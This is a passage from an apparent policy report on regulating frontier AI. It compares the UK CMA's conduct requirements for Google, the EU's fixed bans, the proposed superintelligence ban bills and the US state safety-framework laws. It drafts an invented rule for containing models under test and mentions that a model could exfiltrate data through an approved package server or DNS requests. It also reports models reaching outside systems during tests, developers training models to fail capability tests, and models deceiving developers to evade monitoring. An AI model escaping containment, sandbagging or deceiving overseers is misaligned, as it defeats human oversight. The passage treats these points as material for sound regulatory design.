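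The CMA expected to decide by the end of the year. It was still analysing the responses in early November, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026).

Critics doubt that the package will do much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute predicted in *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) that the January proposals would fail to promote fair dealing and open choices. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed to studies of earlier choice screens, including Microsoft's for browsers, which found modest and short-lived effects. Nobody can test either prediction against British results yet.

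### Inside the fair-ranking decision

The fair-ranking requirement governs how Google orders its unpaid search results, including the results it uses in AI-written answers. Google must rank them by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, regardless of whether a publisher buys advertising from it. It must explain how it ranks and give notice of material changes. It must also let publishers challenge penalties and report changes that damage a market. The CMA published its reasons as *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026).

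Publishers, which for the CMA means anyone who puts content on the web, had complained that Google unfairly moved sites up or down in search results, gave too little warning of changes, ignored the effects on other markets and handled complaints badly. The CMA concluded that publishers' distrust of Google could deter investment and that sudden changes imposed avoidable costs. Its final decision relied mostly on testimony and argument from written responses, roundtables, meetings and confidential submissions by Google. The respondents included Trainline, Skyscanner, Yelp, easyJet and several newspaper groups.

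Google warned in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that some of the four proposals would disproportionately affect users, businesses and its own ability to innovate and invest in the UK. It also made detailed counter-proposals on ranking, many of which affected the final text.

| Subject | CMA's proposal in January | What Google asked for | Final version in June |
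|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of ranking changes | At least 30 business days | 30 days if publishers can respond to the change, otherwise 15 | 30 days if publishers can respond to the change, otherwise 15 |
| New search features | A note that the requirement should not hinder them | An exemption for all launches and improvements, for up to six months or longer if Google notified the CMA | An exemption for new features from one duty, for up to six months unless the CMA approves more |
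| Damage to other markets | Google investigates and publishes a report if complaints suggest damage | The CMA should investigate; any reporting duty should start only at 50 similar complaints | The CMA investigates; Google alerts it if 50 publishers give feedback within 30 business days |
| First check on compliance | An independent audit | An audit led by Google, with CMA oversight | A plan from Google, with details of its internal policies and controls |
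| Compliance reports | Every six months | Every year | Every six months in the first year, then yearly if the CMA is satisfied |

In every row, the final version is closer than the draft to what Google wanted. This is some evidence that the regulated firm has more influence than anyone else over a requirement written for it alone, although several of the changes are sensible. Longer notice is of little use to a publisher who cannot act on it, and a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates whether its own policy has damaged a market. The CMA also kept the exemption for new features much narrower than Google wanted. The exemption suspends only Google's duty to judge its own products by the same criteria as other companies' products, and only for as long as Google needs to work out where a feature should rank.

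Publishers also gained some things. The CMA defined a material change in the requirement itself, rather than in the notes as the draft had done, and checked the definition against past changes by Google. For example, a policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button would have counted as a change that publishers could respond to. The CMA also added a standard of 14 business days for Google to answer publishers who ask it to reconsider a manual penalty. Sites in the same corporate group count separately among the 50 publishers.

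The CMA rejected requests to extend the requirement to paid results and to provide independent dispute settlement beyond cases where Google has manually excluded a site from its index. Some respondents wanted "objective" defined by standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA thought the plain meaning was clear enough. It also refused to shorten Google's six-month compliance period.

The CMA explains some points more fully than others. Its only stated reason for choosing 50 publishers, rather than 20 or 100, is to keep discussions targeted and proportionate. It says in one sentence that it found no other requirement that would be equally effective. It is more specific about proportionality, saying that the value of Google's search service would have to rise by less than 0.01 per cent for the benefits to outweigh the costs. Google replied that the CMA had underestimated the costs and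 had too little evidence of benefits. The CMA answered that its changes dealt with the complaint about costs.

The decision to drop the independent audit matters most for safety. Several publishers had supported an audit as a way to build trust. The CMA can still demand information, commission a report from an outside expert or open an investigation, but its first evidence of compliance will come from Google. That is tolerable in search because thousands of businesses watch their rankings, but no comparable group of outsiders sees an AI developer's internal tests.

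### Promises in place of requirements

The CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. To address several complaints about their app stores, it then accepted commitments from the companies instead of imposing requirements. It published the proposed commitments on 10 February 2026 and the final ones on 1 April, according to its case pages *Google's mobile platform* and *Apple's mobile platform*. Both companies promised to review and rank apps fairly and not to misuse the data of apps in their stores. Apple also promised to deal fairly with developers who ask for access to features of its operating system. The CMA had received 53 responses, 34 of them from individuals and small developers.

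The Act lets a firm make binding commitments only while the CMA is investigating it for a suspected breach of a requirement. Apple and Google had no app-store requirements to breach, so a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority demurs from imposing conduct requirements*, calls their commitments non-binding.

The CMA relied on the threat of stricter regulation. In *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), it warned that it could bring forward specific requirements if Apple routinely refused requests for access without good reason. It added that a firm that broke its commitments would be unlikely to get the same treatment again.

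The promises went from proposal to final version in seven weeks, whereas the fair-ranking requirement took twenty weeks and gave Google another six months to comply. But the firms would offer only what they found acceptable. An industry coalition quoted by Computer Weekly objected that Parliament had intended binding rules and that the promises dealt largely with process. The consumer group Which? thought the monitoring reasonable, but noted that more of the reporting would go privately to the CMA than under a conduct requirement.

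Promises did not settle the more expensive question of payments. Apple forbids UK developers to direct customers to cheaper ways of paying outside the app, a practice known as steering, and Google restricts it. On 30 June 2026 the CMA proposed a requirement for Google on steering. Six days earlier, Google had announced new worldwide terms that allowed steering under some restrictions and changed its fees, according to News Anyway's *CMA adds Katie Kapernaros to Google mobile subcommittee, replacing Martin Coleman* (2026). The timing suggests that Google hoped to influence the outcome, but the terms were global, so the CMA was probably not the only reason for them.

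A regulator that can write requirements evidently has bargaining power before it writes any. AI developers have made many voluntary safety promises, and such a regulator could probably get better ones. App developers can report a broken promise by Apple, but a safety regulator would gain very little from promises about internal testing unless it also had the right to inspect.

### An illustration: isolating models under test

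The CMA cannot use this Act for AI safety. It can designate a firm only for its market power and strategic position, which are not necessarily linked to danger, as in the example of the invented laboratory with few customers. Any requirements it then imposes must serve users' interests in fair treatment, choice or information, whereas a duty to keep a model inside its test environment mainly protects outsiders who may never have used the developer's products. Ministers can amend the permitted types of requirement but not these three objectives, so a British safety regime of this kind would need a new statute.

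Suppose that Parliament passed such a law, with preventing severe harm as an objective and containing models as a permitted type of requirement. Suppose also that an authority has designated a developer that tests its models' hacking abilities before release. The requirement below is invented, including its numbers.

Its purpose is to prevent a model under test from reaching any system that the developer has not approved, and to make sure that the developer notices and stops the test if this happens. It applies to tests in which a model can run code or use other software tools, and the developer has either asked it to attack a computer system or weakened its usual safeguards. The wording might be:

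1. The developer must not begin a test until a named member of staff has approved a list of the systems that the model may contact.
2. The developer must block all other connections with controls that the model cannot alter, and must keep a record of blocked attempts outside the test environment.
3. Before it first uses a test environment, and again before it tests a more capable model there, the developer must have people who did not build the environment try to break out of it. It must repair any weakness they find before the test begins.
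4. If a model contacts a system that is not on the list, the developer must stop the test within 15 minutes of detecting the contact and notify the authority within 24 hours.

An interpretative note would explain that a model can contact a system indirectly. It might send data through an approved server that supplies software packages, or hide data in requests to the service that looks up internet addresses. If the data reached an unlisted system by either route, the developer would have to treat that as contact with the system.

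To show compliance, the developer would keep the signed lists, the connection records and the reports of the people who tried to break out. Every six months it would tell the authority how many tests it had run, how many connections it had blocked and how long its staff had taken to stop a test in a drill. These records would be weak evidence on their own, because they would omit any connection the monitoring system missed. Inspectors should be able to set up a harmless server outside the environment, try without warning to reach it from inside, and check that the developer's controls block and record the attempt.

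The authority would review the requirement every year, and immediately after a model at any designated developer contacted a system that was not on its list. It would also review the requirement if a developer showed that another method was at least as safe. A single contact with an unlisted system would be enough to trigger a review, whereas the trigger in the Google case involved 50 publishers. One escape may be serious enough to justify a change, and waiting for a pattern of complaints would defeat the purpose of regulating in advance.

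To write even these four clauses well, the authority would need to know:

- which tests the developer runs, on whose computers, and whether outside contractors run some of them;
- which tests need a live connection, and what the developer would lose if it used copies of the outside systems instead;
- how good its models are at finding flaws in the software that isolates them;
- how quickly its staff can detect a connection and shut down a test in which hundreds of copies of a model may be running;
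- how past containment failures began, including near misses that the developer never published.

The developer holds nearly all of this information. The authority could get some of it from cloud providers, contractors, former employees and other developers, and could compel the rest if the statute gave it the power. But publishing a draft and waiting for the other side to respond, as the CMA did, would not be enough. The authority would need drills and incident records to learn, for example, whether the 15 minutes in clause 4 is far too long for a fast attack or impossibly short for a large test.

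The CMA's proportionality test would also be hard to apply. Physically disconnecting the test computers would be safer than a list of approved connections, and easier to inspect, but more onerous for a developer whose tests need outside software. If the two methods were equally effective, the authority would have to choose the list. Nobody can show that they are equally effective against a model that may be better than its developers at finding flaws. A safety statute should therefore specify who has to prove that the less onerous method is as effective. There is a good case for putting that burden on the developer, since a failure would harm people outside the firm who have no say in whether the test takes place.

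### Whether tailoring is worth the trouble

The first argument for tailoring requirements is that they can fit how a particular firm works. The CMA could base an exemption on how Google tests new search features and check its definitions against changes Google had made. Legislators writing for every search engine could not have been so specific. AI developers also differ in how they test models. One may use its own data centre, while another rents computers or pays a contractor.

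The invented requirement weakens this argument somewhat, because its four clauses could apply to every developer that runs such tests, with different lists of approved systems and perhaps different time limits. Tailoring is useful for the parts of a duty that depend on a firm's systems, which may be a small share of the text.

Supporters also argue that a regulator can learn. The user-choice proposal is the best example, as the CMA changed it within eight months to include AI assistants. If Parliament had written the January version into a statute, somebody would now have to persuade it to legislate again. (Whether even eight months is fast enough for AI is a separate question.)

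So far, though, the CMA has mainly learned from consultation, before its requirements took effect. Google has until mid-December 2026 to comply with the fair ranking requirement, so the CMA has little experience of correcting a requirement that works badly. It may also struggle to tell whether this requirement works. No respondent proposed a specific measure of effectiveness, and the CMA plans to rely heavily on the views of Google and the businesses affected. A safety authority would need a better measure, such as results from repeated attempts to break out of test environments, because a year without incidents may not mean that a developer's conduct was safe.

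Opponents reply that the regulator depends on the firm for information. The fair-ranking decision partly supports them, since Google supplied both technical detail and alternative wording. SCiDA, a research team that attended the CMA's roundtables, reported a related worry that Google would interpret vague requirements in ways that minimise their effect on competition. Powers to demand documents and commission expert reports reduce this dependence, as do consultations in which the firm's opponents can contradict it. A safety regulator would have those powers but would hear much less from such opponents. It would have to pay inspectors and independent testers for the kind of scrutiny that publishers gave the CMA for free. A fixed prohibition on unsafe testing wouldn't avoid this cost, because somebody would still have to find out what the developer had done.

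Unequal treatment is a harder objection. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that the publisher requirement binds Google while other AI developers face only the general law. The difference makes sense in competition policy, because publishers can refuse a smaller AI company but need to appear on Google, so the same conduct does more harm when Google engages in it. That reasoning does not apply to safety, because a model that escapes from a small laboratory can do as much damage as one that escapes from a large company, and customers may move to whichever developer has the lighter duties. An authority could justify different requirements by differences in risk, for example if only one developer tests its models on live networks, but not by market share. It should have to publish its reasons for treating two similar developers differently.

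The last objection is that this approach needs many skilled staff. The CMA took just over 17 months from opening the search case to impose three requirements on one firm, and it must keep all of them under review. It also agreed to investigate damage to other markets itself, which it had first meant Google to do. If an authority wrote four requirements for each of the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count, it would have 20 to 40 to draft, consult on, monitor and revise. The developers also want to hire the people who could do this work well.

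An authority could save much of this work by writing one common text and varying it only where a firm's systems require it. The app-store promises had roughly this form, since three subjects applied to both Apple and Google and one applied only to Apple. A common text would also answer much of the complaint about unequal treatment. But the more the authority relied on it, the closer the regime would come to a fixed list written by a regulator instead of a legislature.

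## Writing a fixed list of prohibited practices

A legislature that writes the duties itself has to choose wording that will suit every firm and product the law covers, including those that do not exist yet.

### The parts of a prohibition

A prohibition usually has an actor, a forbidden act, a condition, an exception and some facts that an enforcer must prove. The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has all of these. The actor is anyone who markets such a system, puts it into service or uses it. The forbidden act is inferring a person's emotions, and the condition is that this happens at work or in education. There is an exception for medical and safety reasons. An enforcer must prove that the system was meant to infer emotions in one of those places or did so, but need not prove that anyone intended or suffered harm.

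Changing one part of a ban can make it much wider or narrower. Under Article 5's ban on manipulation, an enforcer must also show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These requirements exclude ordinary advertising, but they make a case harder to win.

The emotion ban is arguably both over-inclusive, because it forbids some harmless conduct, and under-inclusive, because it permits some conduct that does the harm the legislature wanted to prevent. A call centre that used software to detect frustration in its employees' voices, only so that it could offer them a break, would probably violate the ban unless it could show a genuine health or safety reason. The ban does not stop the call centre from using the same software on its customers, though data protection law might.

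Broader wording covers more harmful cases, but usually more harmless ones too. In safety law, a ban may be too narrow to prevent a disaster, or so broad that it stops the research that would have prevented one.

### Two European lists

Articles 5 to 7 of the Digital Markets Act bind every company the European Commission has designated as a gatekeeper. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first report on how the Act is working, counts seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services between them.

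| Article | Examples of the obligations | Can the Commission specify what one firm must do? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Do not combine personal data from different services without consent; do not make people sign up to one designated service in order to use another | Only to counter circumvention |
| 6 | Do not rank your own products above other companies'; let other companies' apps and devices work with your operating system; share search data with other search engines | Yes |
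| 7 | Let other messaging services exchange messages with yours | Yes |

Companies can follow most of Article 5 without further instructions. Google, for example, no longer makes people open a Gmail account to set up an Android phone. Articles 6 and 7 leave more details open, largely because they contain more duties to act. A company can stop a practice on a given date, but to let other devices work with its operating system, it needs to know which devices, which functions and how soon.

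The same wording can also place very different burdens on different firms. Article 7 applies only to messaging, and Meta owns both designated messaging services, WhatsApp and Messenger.

The original eight bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to everyone and took effect in February 2025. Besides manipulation and emotion recognition, they cover exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion. They also cover live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

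Nearly all of these prohibitions cover uses of AI on people. None deals with how a developer trains a model, contains it during tests or protects its weights. The Act also exempts most research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or enters service. A developer whose model broke out of a test environment would therefore probably not have breached Article 5.

The bans on abusive sexual imagery that the 2026 amendment added come closer to regulating safety conduct, because they require safeguards before a system reaches the market. They have applied since 2 December 2026. The legislature attached them to a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify and postpone other parts of the Act. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing, but it cannot add a ban itself, although it can add to the Act's separate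 list of high-risk uses, which are legal but regulated. The legislature evidently wanted to decide on outright bans itself.

### How a fixed list bends

The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission open a proceeding to specify what Article 6 or 7 requires of one gatekeeper, and gives it six months to finish. The first two decisions, in March 2025, concerned Apple. One specified how Apple must let other companies' devices, such as watches and earbuds, use iPhone functions. The other covered how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

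In January 2026 the Commission opened two more proceedings on Google. The first concerns how far other companies' AI services can use the Android functions that Google's own assistant uses. The second concerns the search data that Google must share with other search engines, including whether AI chatbot providers may have it. Both were still open when the Commission reported in April. Specification has let the Commission apply the Act, which the legislature finished two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to a new kind of product without asking for new legislation.

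A specification decision is much like one of the CMA's conduct requirements in that it is detailed and applies to a single firm. However, the Commission has less freedom than the CMA, because the legislature has already set the duty and the Commission can only decide how the firm must carry it out.

All four proceedings concerned positive duties to share data or make products work together. A safety list of simple prohibitions might need less specification, but many safety prohibitions are in effect positive duties. For example, "Do not test a dangerous model without isolation" requires the developer to isolate the model, and someone has to specify how strict the isolation must be.

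Most adjustments to the rules happen less formally. The European Commission describes constant dialogue with gatekeepers and other companies as its main way of enforcing the Act. It closed one investigation of Apple without finding a breach after Apple changed how users choose their default apps. It has also discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data without consent applies to training AI models. The answer is of great commercial importance, and much of it may be worked out in private meetings. Companies, campaigners and academics told the review they wanted to know more about these talks, and the Commission agreed it could share more. The British regime is more open on this point because the CMA publishes drafts and reasons.

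The Commission can also update the duties through delegated acts, after a market investigation. It can extend an existing duty to another type of service on the Act's list, to more users or to other kinds of data, or say in more detail how gatekeepers must perform it. It must propose legislation to create an entirely new duty or add a type of service to the list.

Many respondents to the April 2026 review wanted the Commission to add generative AI to the listed services, which include search engines and browsers. The Commission declined to propose any amendment. *DMA Review*, its questions and answers on the review, explains that two years of experience were too little to justify a major revision, and that existing duties already cover AI when it forms part of a designated service. The Commission will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which have been on the list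 from the start.

The Commission was assessing its own work, and an authority has an obvious reason to prefer powers it already holds. Still, the Google proceedings support its claim that the old wording can cover some AI services. The wording applies in that case because the complaint that a dominant company favours its own product is familiar. A new kind of danger would be much harder to fit into an old category.

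In Germany, by contrast, section 19a of the competition statute, in force since January 2021, lets the Federal Cartel Office designate a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". The designation lasts five years but does not itself prohibit any conduct. The office may then prohibit the company from any of seven types of conduct listed in the statute, such as favouring its own services or making it difficult for users to take their data elsewhere. The company can argue that its conduct is objectively justified, but must prove the facts behind the argument. The office has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

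A safety law could borrow this closed menu. The legislature might list ten prohibited practices and let an authority activate each ban for developers whose models have become capable enough for it to matter. This would avoid burdening developers that pose little risk and would prevent the authority from inventing new prohibitions. But even an obviously reckless practice would stay legal until the authority issued its order.

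### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed much more ambitious prohibitions. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which was drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligent system.

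The first difficulty is defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives one definition. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports a narrower one in the bill as introduced. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, uses a definition that the introduced bill kept almost word for word, while ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another of Sobel's proposals, which has a different definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most demanding definition.

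| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| British kill-switch amendment | AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability |
| American bill, sponsors' summary | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
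| American bill, The Standard's account | AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or can act to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Draft treaty | AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |

The scope of a ban depends heavily on whether its definition says "a broad range", "most" or "all" tasks. Existing models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks already, so the sponsors' summary could be read as banning products that are on sale. Under the treaty's definition, a system that could overthrow a government but was poor at one kind of puzzle would be legal. The British bill defines forbidden systems by what they can do to the state rather than by comparison with people, which is closer to the harm. But whether a system is forbidden then depends partly on the state's defences, so a forbidden system could become lawful without being changed if the police and army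 secured their computers better.

Nobody can safely observe a breach of the British definition, since the only conclusive proof would be the damage itself. The drafters dealt with this by criminalising earlier steps. In ControlAI's draft, people commit an offence if they intentionally carry out activities designed to develop superintelligence or make it easier to develop, or if they recklessly disregard the risk of doing so. Those activities include deliberate, material improvements to any of four "precursor skills" of an AI system:

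- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into harmful acts;
- acquiring money;
- developing dangerous technology, such as weapons.

In each case the system must be able to do this without meaningful human direction. Under the draft, an activity that materially improves one of these skills is presumed to have carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

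A security company might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the company can repair the weaknesses. The draft defines the precursor skill as gaining unauthorised access, but a model that can break in with permission can generally do so without it. The company would have deliberately improved a precursor skill, and the draft rules out the defence that it intended to produce benefits. Even though nobody would call its model superintelligent, the company could be guilty of an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

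The draft also bans AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves, which would probably affect leading developers immediately. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving the next one. Under the draft, such research would be a crime even after the 14 days if the model chose its own methods without a person approving each stage in advance.

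These broad offences make evasion harder. A developer could not escape liability by saying that its work was secondary to other research or that it had followed a voluntary code. Suppliers of computing power would have to report customers they suspected of breaking the law. A developer could still move its training abroad, and most leading developers are already outside Britain. The American bill would apply where many more of them operate.

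Both bills contain a fixed ban on superintelligence but rely on adjustable requirements to make it workable, so an official would decide much of what developers have to do from month to month. The British draft requires a minister to prescribe precautions against improving the four skills, publish the reasoning behind them and review that reasoning at least every six months. The American bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, and the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year.

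ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a country should ban superintelligence even if others do not, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) replies that a ban would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic gains from more capable AI. This objection is stronger against the pause and the precursor offences than against the ban itself, because a system that nobody can control cannot be relied on to deliver those gains. ControlAI accepts that precursors often have other uses, which is a good reason to define the precursor offences much more narrowly than its draft does.

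Neither bill is close to becoming law. More than 70 British legislators support Sobel's, but the government says it is the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel's bill was due a second reading on 13 November, and bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the American bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which improves its chances somewhat. But the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto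 it.

### Releasing a capable model without safeguards

A narrower ban might read: "A developer must not release a model that can take over the standard test network without human help, unless the developer verifies its users' identities and blocks requests for help with attacks." (The wording is invented, as is the test network.)

OpenAI's leaders support the general idea. Phillips quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as writing that progress beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". But somebody has to judge in each case whether safeguards are "sufficient", and a fixed prohibition would have to name both the capability and the safeguards.

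Breaches of this ban would be fairly easy to observe, because anyone can see that a developer has released a model, and outsiders can check whether the developer verifies users. Capability is harder to establish, because a model's score depends on the tools and effort that testers give it. A developer could try to avoid the ban by testing with little effort or training the model to fail the test. It could also keep the model for its own use, or call a release to hundreds of companies a private trial. The statute could rule out the private trial tactic by defining release as giving access to anyone outside the developer.

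Suppose a model fails the test when it is released, but passes three months later after users connect it to better software. A ban on releasing such a model would not apply, since the developer released it lawfully. A ban on continuing to supply it would oblige the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that had published the weights could do neither. Amazon has just published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, and cannot verify the identity of everyone who runs a copy. A ban on continued supply would therefore forbid developers to publish the weights of any model above the threshold. A legislature may want that result, but it should decide on it openly and deliberately.

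The wording would become outdated quickly. Users will find ways around the named safeguards, and a developer could legally keep using those safeguards after they had stopped working. The test might also become too strict, because the law would still restrict models that no longer posed much danger once ordinary companies had learned to defend against the attacks in the test.

### Making false statements about risk

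California's SB 53 already prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This wording should last well because whether a statement is misleading does not depend on any particular technology. However, while the statement is usually public, the proof that it is false is in the developer's test results and internal messages. To obtain that proof, an enforcer would depend on whistleblowers, powers to demand documents, or an incident that exposed the truth.

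A developer might spend two days, with few tools, checking whether a model can escape from its test environment, and then announce that it "found no evidence" that the model can. The announcement would be literally true but arguably misleading, since readers will assume that the developer looked properly. The good-faith exception may still protect staff who believed that two days were enough. If the developer also had to publish how long it tested and with what tools, readers could judge for themselves whether the testing was adequate.

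Developers can most easily evade the ban by saying very little or by avoiding finding out about dangers, so it needs a companion duty to test and publish. The exception is also useful, because without it lawyers might advise developers to say nothing about uncertain dangers, and the public would learn less. The British draft gives honest mistakes more protection, because its offence of giving officials false information requires proof that the person intended to conceal something. Such intent is difficult to prove, so that version would probably catch only flagrant lies.

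### Testing offensive capabilities without isolation

The last candidate might read: "Nobody may test a model's ability to attack computer systems while the model can reach any system outside the test environment."

Outsiders could rarely observe a breach of a prohibition, and even the developer may miss one. Mondaq reports that Anthropic discovered intrusions by its own models only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic said the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the tests.

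That case also shows why it matters whom the ban covers and what a prosecutor must prove. If the ban covers only developers, the partner is not liable. If a prosecutor must prove that someone knew about the connection, neither is liable, because each thought the environment was closed. If no such proof is needed, both are liable and have a strong reason to check the connection before they start. Liability without proof of knowledge seems appropriate for a fine, but too harsh for a prison sentence.

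Under this wording, even a careful developer breaks the law if its model escapes a well-isolated environment through a flaw nobody knew about, because the model could reach an outside system. A ban on testing "without adequate isolation" would treat that developer more fairly, but an official or a court would have to decide what was adequate.

The strict version also bans too much. Many tests need a connection to a server that supplies software, and the ban would make them illegal even if the developer had approved and monitored that server. An exception for approved connections would solve this if the statute also specified who approves them and on what basis. With those additions, the ban would start to resemble the four-clause requirement for isolating models in the previous section.

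The word "reach" should stay usable for a long time because it does not name any method of isolation. The word "test" is easier to evade, since a developer could describe an exercise as a general programming task, give the model the same tools and leave the connection open. A better condition would be that the model can run code and has shown a certain level of hacking ability, whatever the purpose of the exercise. But that level would need updating, so this wording would become outdated sooner than the original.

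### Arguments for and against fixed bans

The best argument for a fixed ban is its clarity. A company can read the ban before acting, and so can an employee who doubts an instruction. An engineer who knows the law forbids outside connections during a hacking test can refuse to open one without judging whether the company's precautions are adequate overall.

The Digital Markets Act was supposed to be clear but has still needed four specification proceedings and constant dialogue, as critics can point out. All four proceedings, however, concerned positive duties. A legislature can reduce the problem by listing only acts that are easy to recognise. By that test, the ban on false statements belongs on a fixed list more clearly than the other three candidates do. A ban on superintelligence does not belong on one until somebody finds a definition that people can check before the damage occurs.

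Fixed bans also have the advantage of treating developers equally, since none can negotiate lighter duties than its competitors. The same rule may still burden some companies more than others, as Meta can point out about Article 7, but this matters less in safety, where a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's. A ban can account for differences in danger by setting conditions, for example by applying only to models that have reached a certain capability.

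The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. When the CMA wrote a requirement for Google, Google's suggestions shaped much of the final text. A gatekeeper that dislikes the Digital Markets Act has to persuade a legislature, which is harder. During the April review, some gatekeepers urged the EU to abolish the Act or change it substantially, but the Commission proposed no changes. Companies can also lobby while a legislature is writing the law, as opponents of SB 53 did when they got its revenue threshold raised. Legislatures sometimes give way after a law passes, too. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, although it kept the existing bans and added more. Bans may be harder to lobby away than detailed duties, perhaps because few politicians want to vote to legalize a banned practice.

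A more serious objection is that firms will follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Some respondents to the Commission's review complained that gatekeepers were sidestepping their obligations. The Digital Markets Act has a general clause against circumvention, including through contracts or product design, and a safety statute could copy it. Such a clause would help against a developer that renamed its hacking tests. But it would also reduce the clarity that justified a fixed ban, because the developer would have to consider what the legislature meant as well as what it wrote.

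Legislators will also fail to think of some dangerous practices. Neither SB 53 nor Article 5 of the AI Act specifically forbids testing offensive capabilities without isolation, although the danger seems obvious after the incidents of 2026. Supporters of fixed bans can reply that an incomplete list is still useful if another part of the law covers what it leaves out.

This reply has limits, because much of safety consists of doing difficult work well. A developer has to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, protect its weights against skilled thieves and notice when a safeguard has stopped working. A legislature could forbid "inadequate testing", but that ban would give developers almost no guidance on how to test a model.

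## Duties whose content the developer writes

Legislatures have mostly dealt with this problem by making developers write the detailed duties themselves. California, New York and Illinois require each large frontier developer to set its own risk thresholds and safeguards in a published safety framework, and to follow that framework. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk work similarly, but the European Commission can decide that a developer's measures are inadequate. Most of the law written specifically for frontier developers therefore uses neither adjustable requirements nor a fixed list of prohibitions.

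Companies began writing these frameworks before legislators required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. New York's legislators also treated frameworks as an established practice, but they added in the findings of the New York State Senate bill that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information.

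### From framework to audit in three states

The three state laws impose the same sequence of duties, mostly in California's words. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to review it at least once a year. Promises in the framework therefore become legally binding, and a developer that breaks one can face a civil penalty even if nobody is harmed.

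Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it has removed and why.

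A model that the developer only uses internally needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which the state must agree to in New York and Illinois.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only once it has caused death or injury or a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

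California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, the following March, an amendment that rewrote it, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert calls New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports a marked departure from California's 15 days. Illinois adopted the same 72-hour deadline in July 2026.

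| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
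| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
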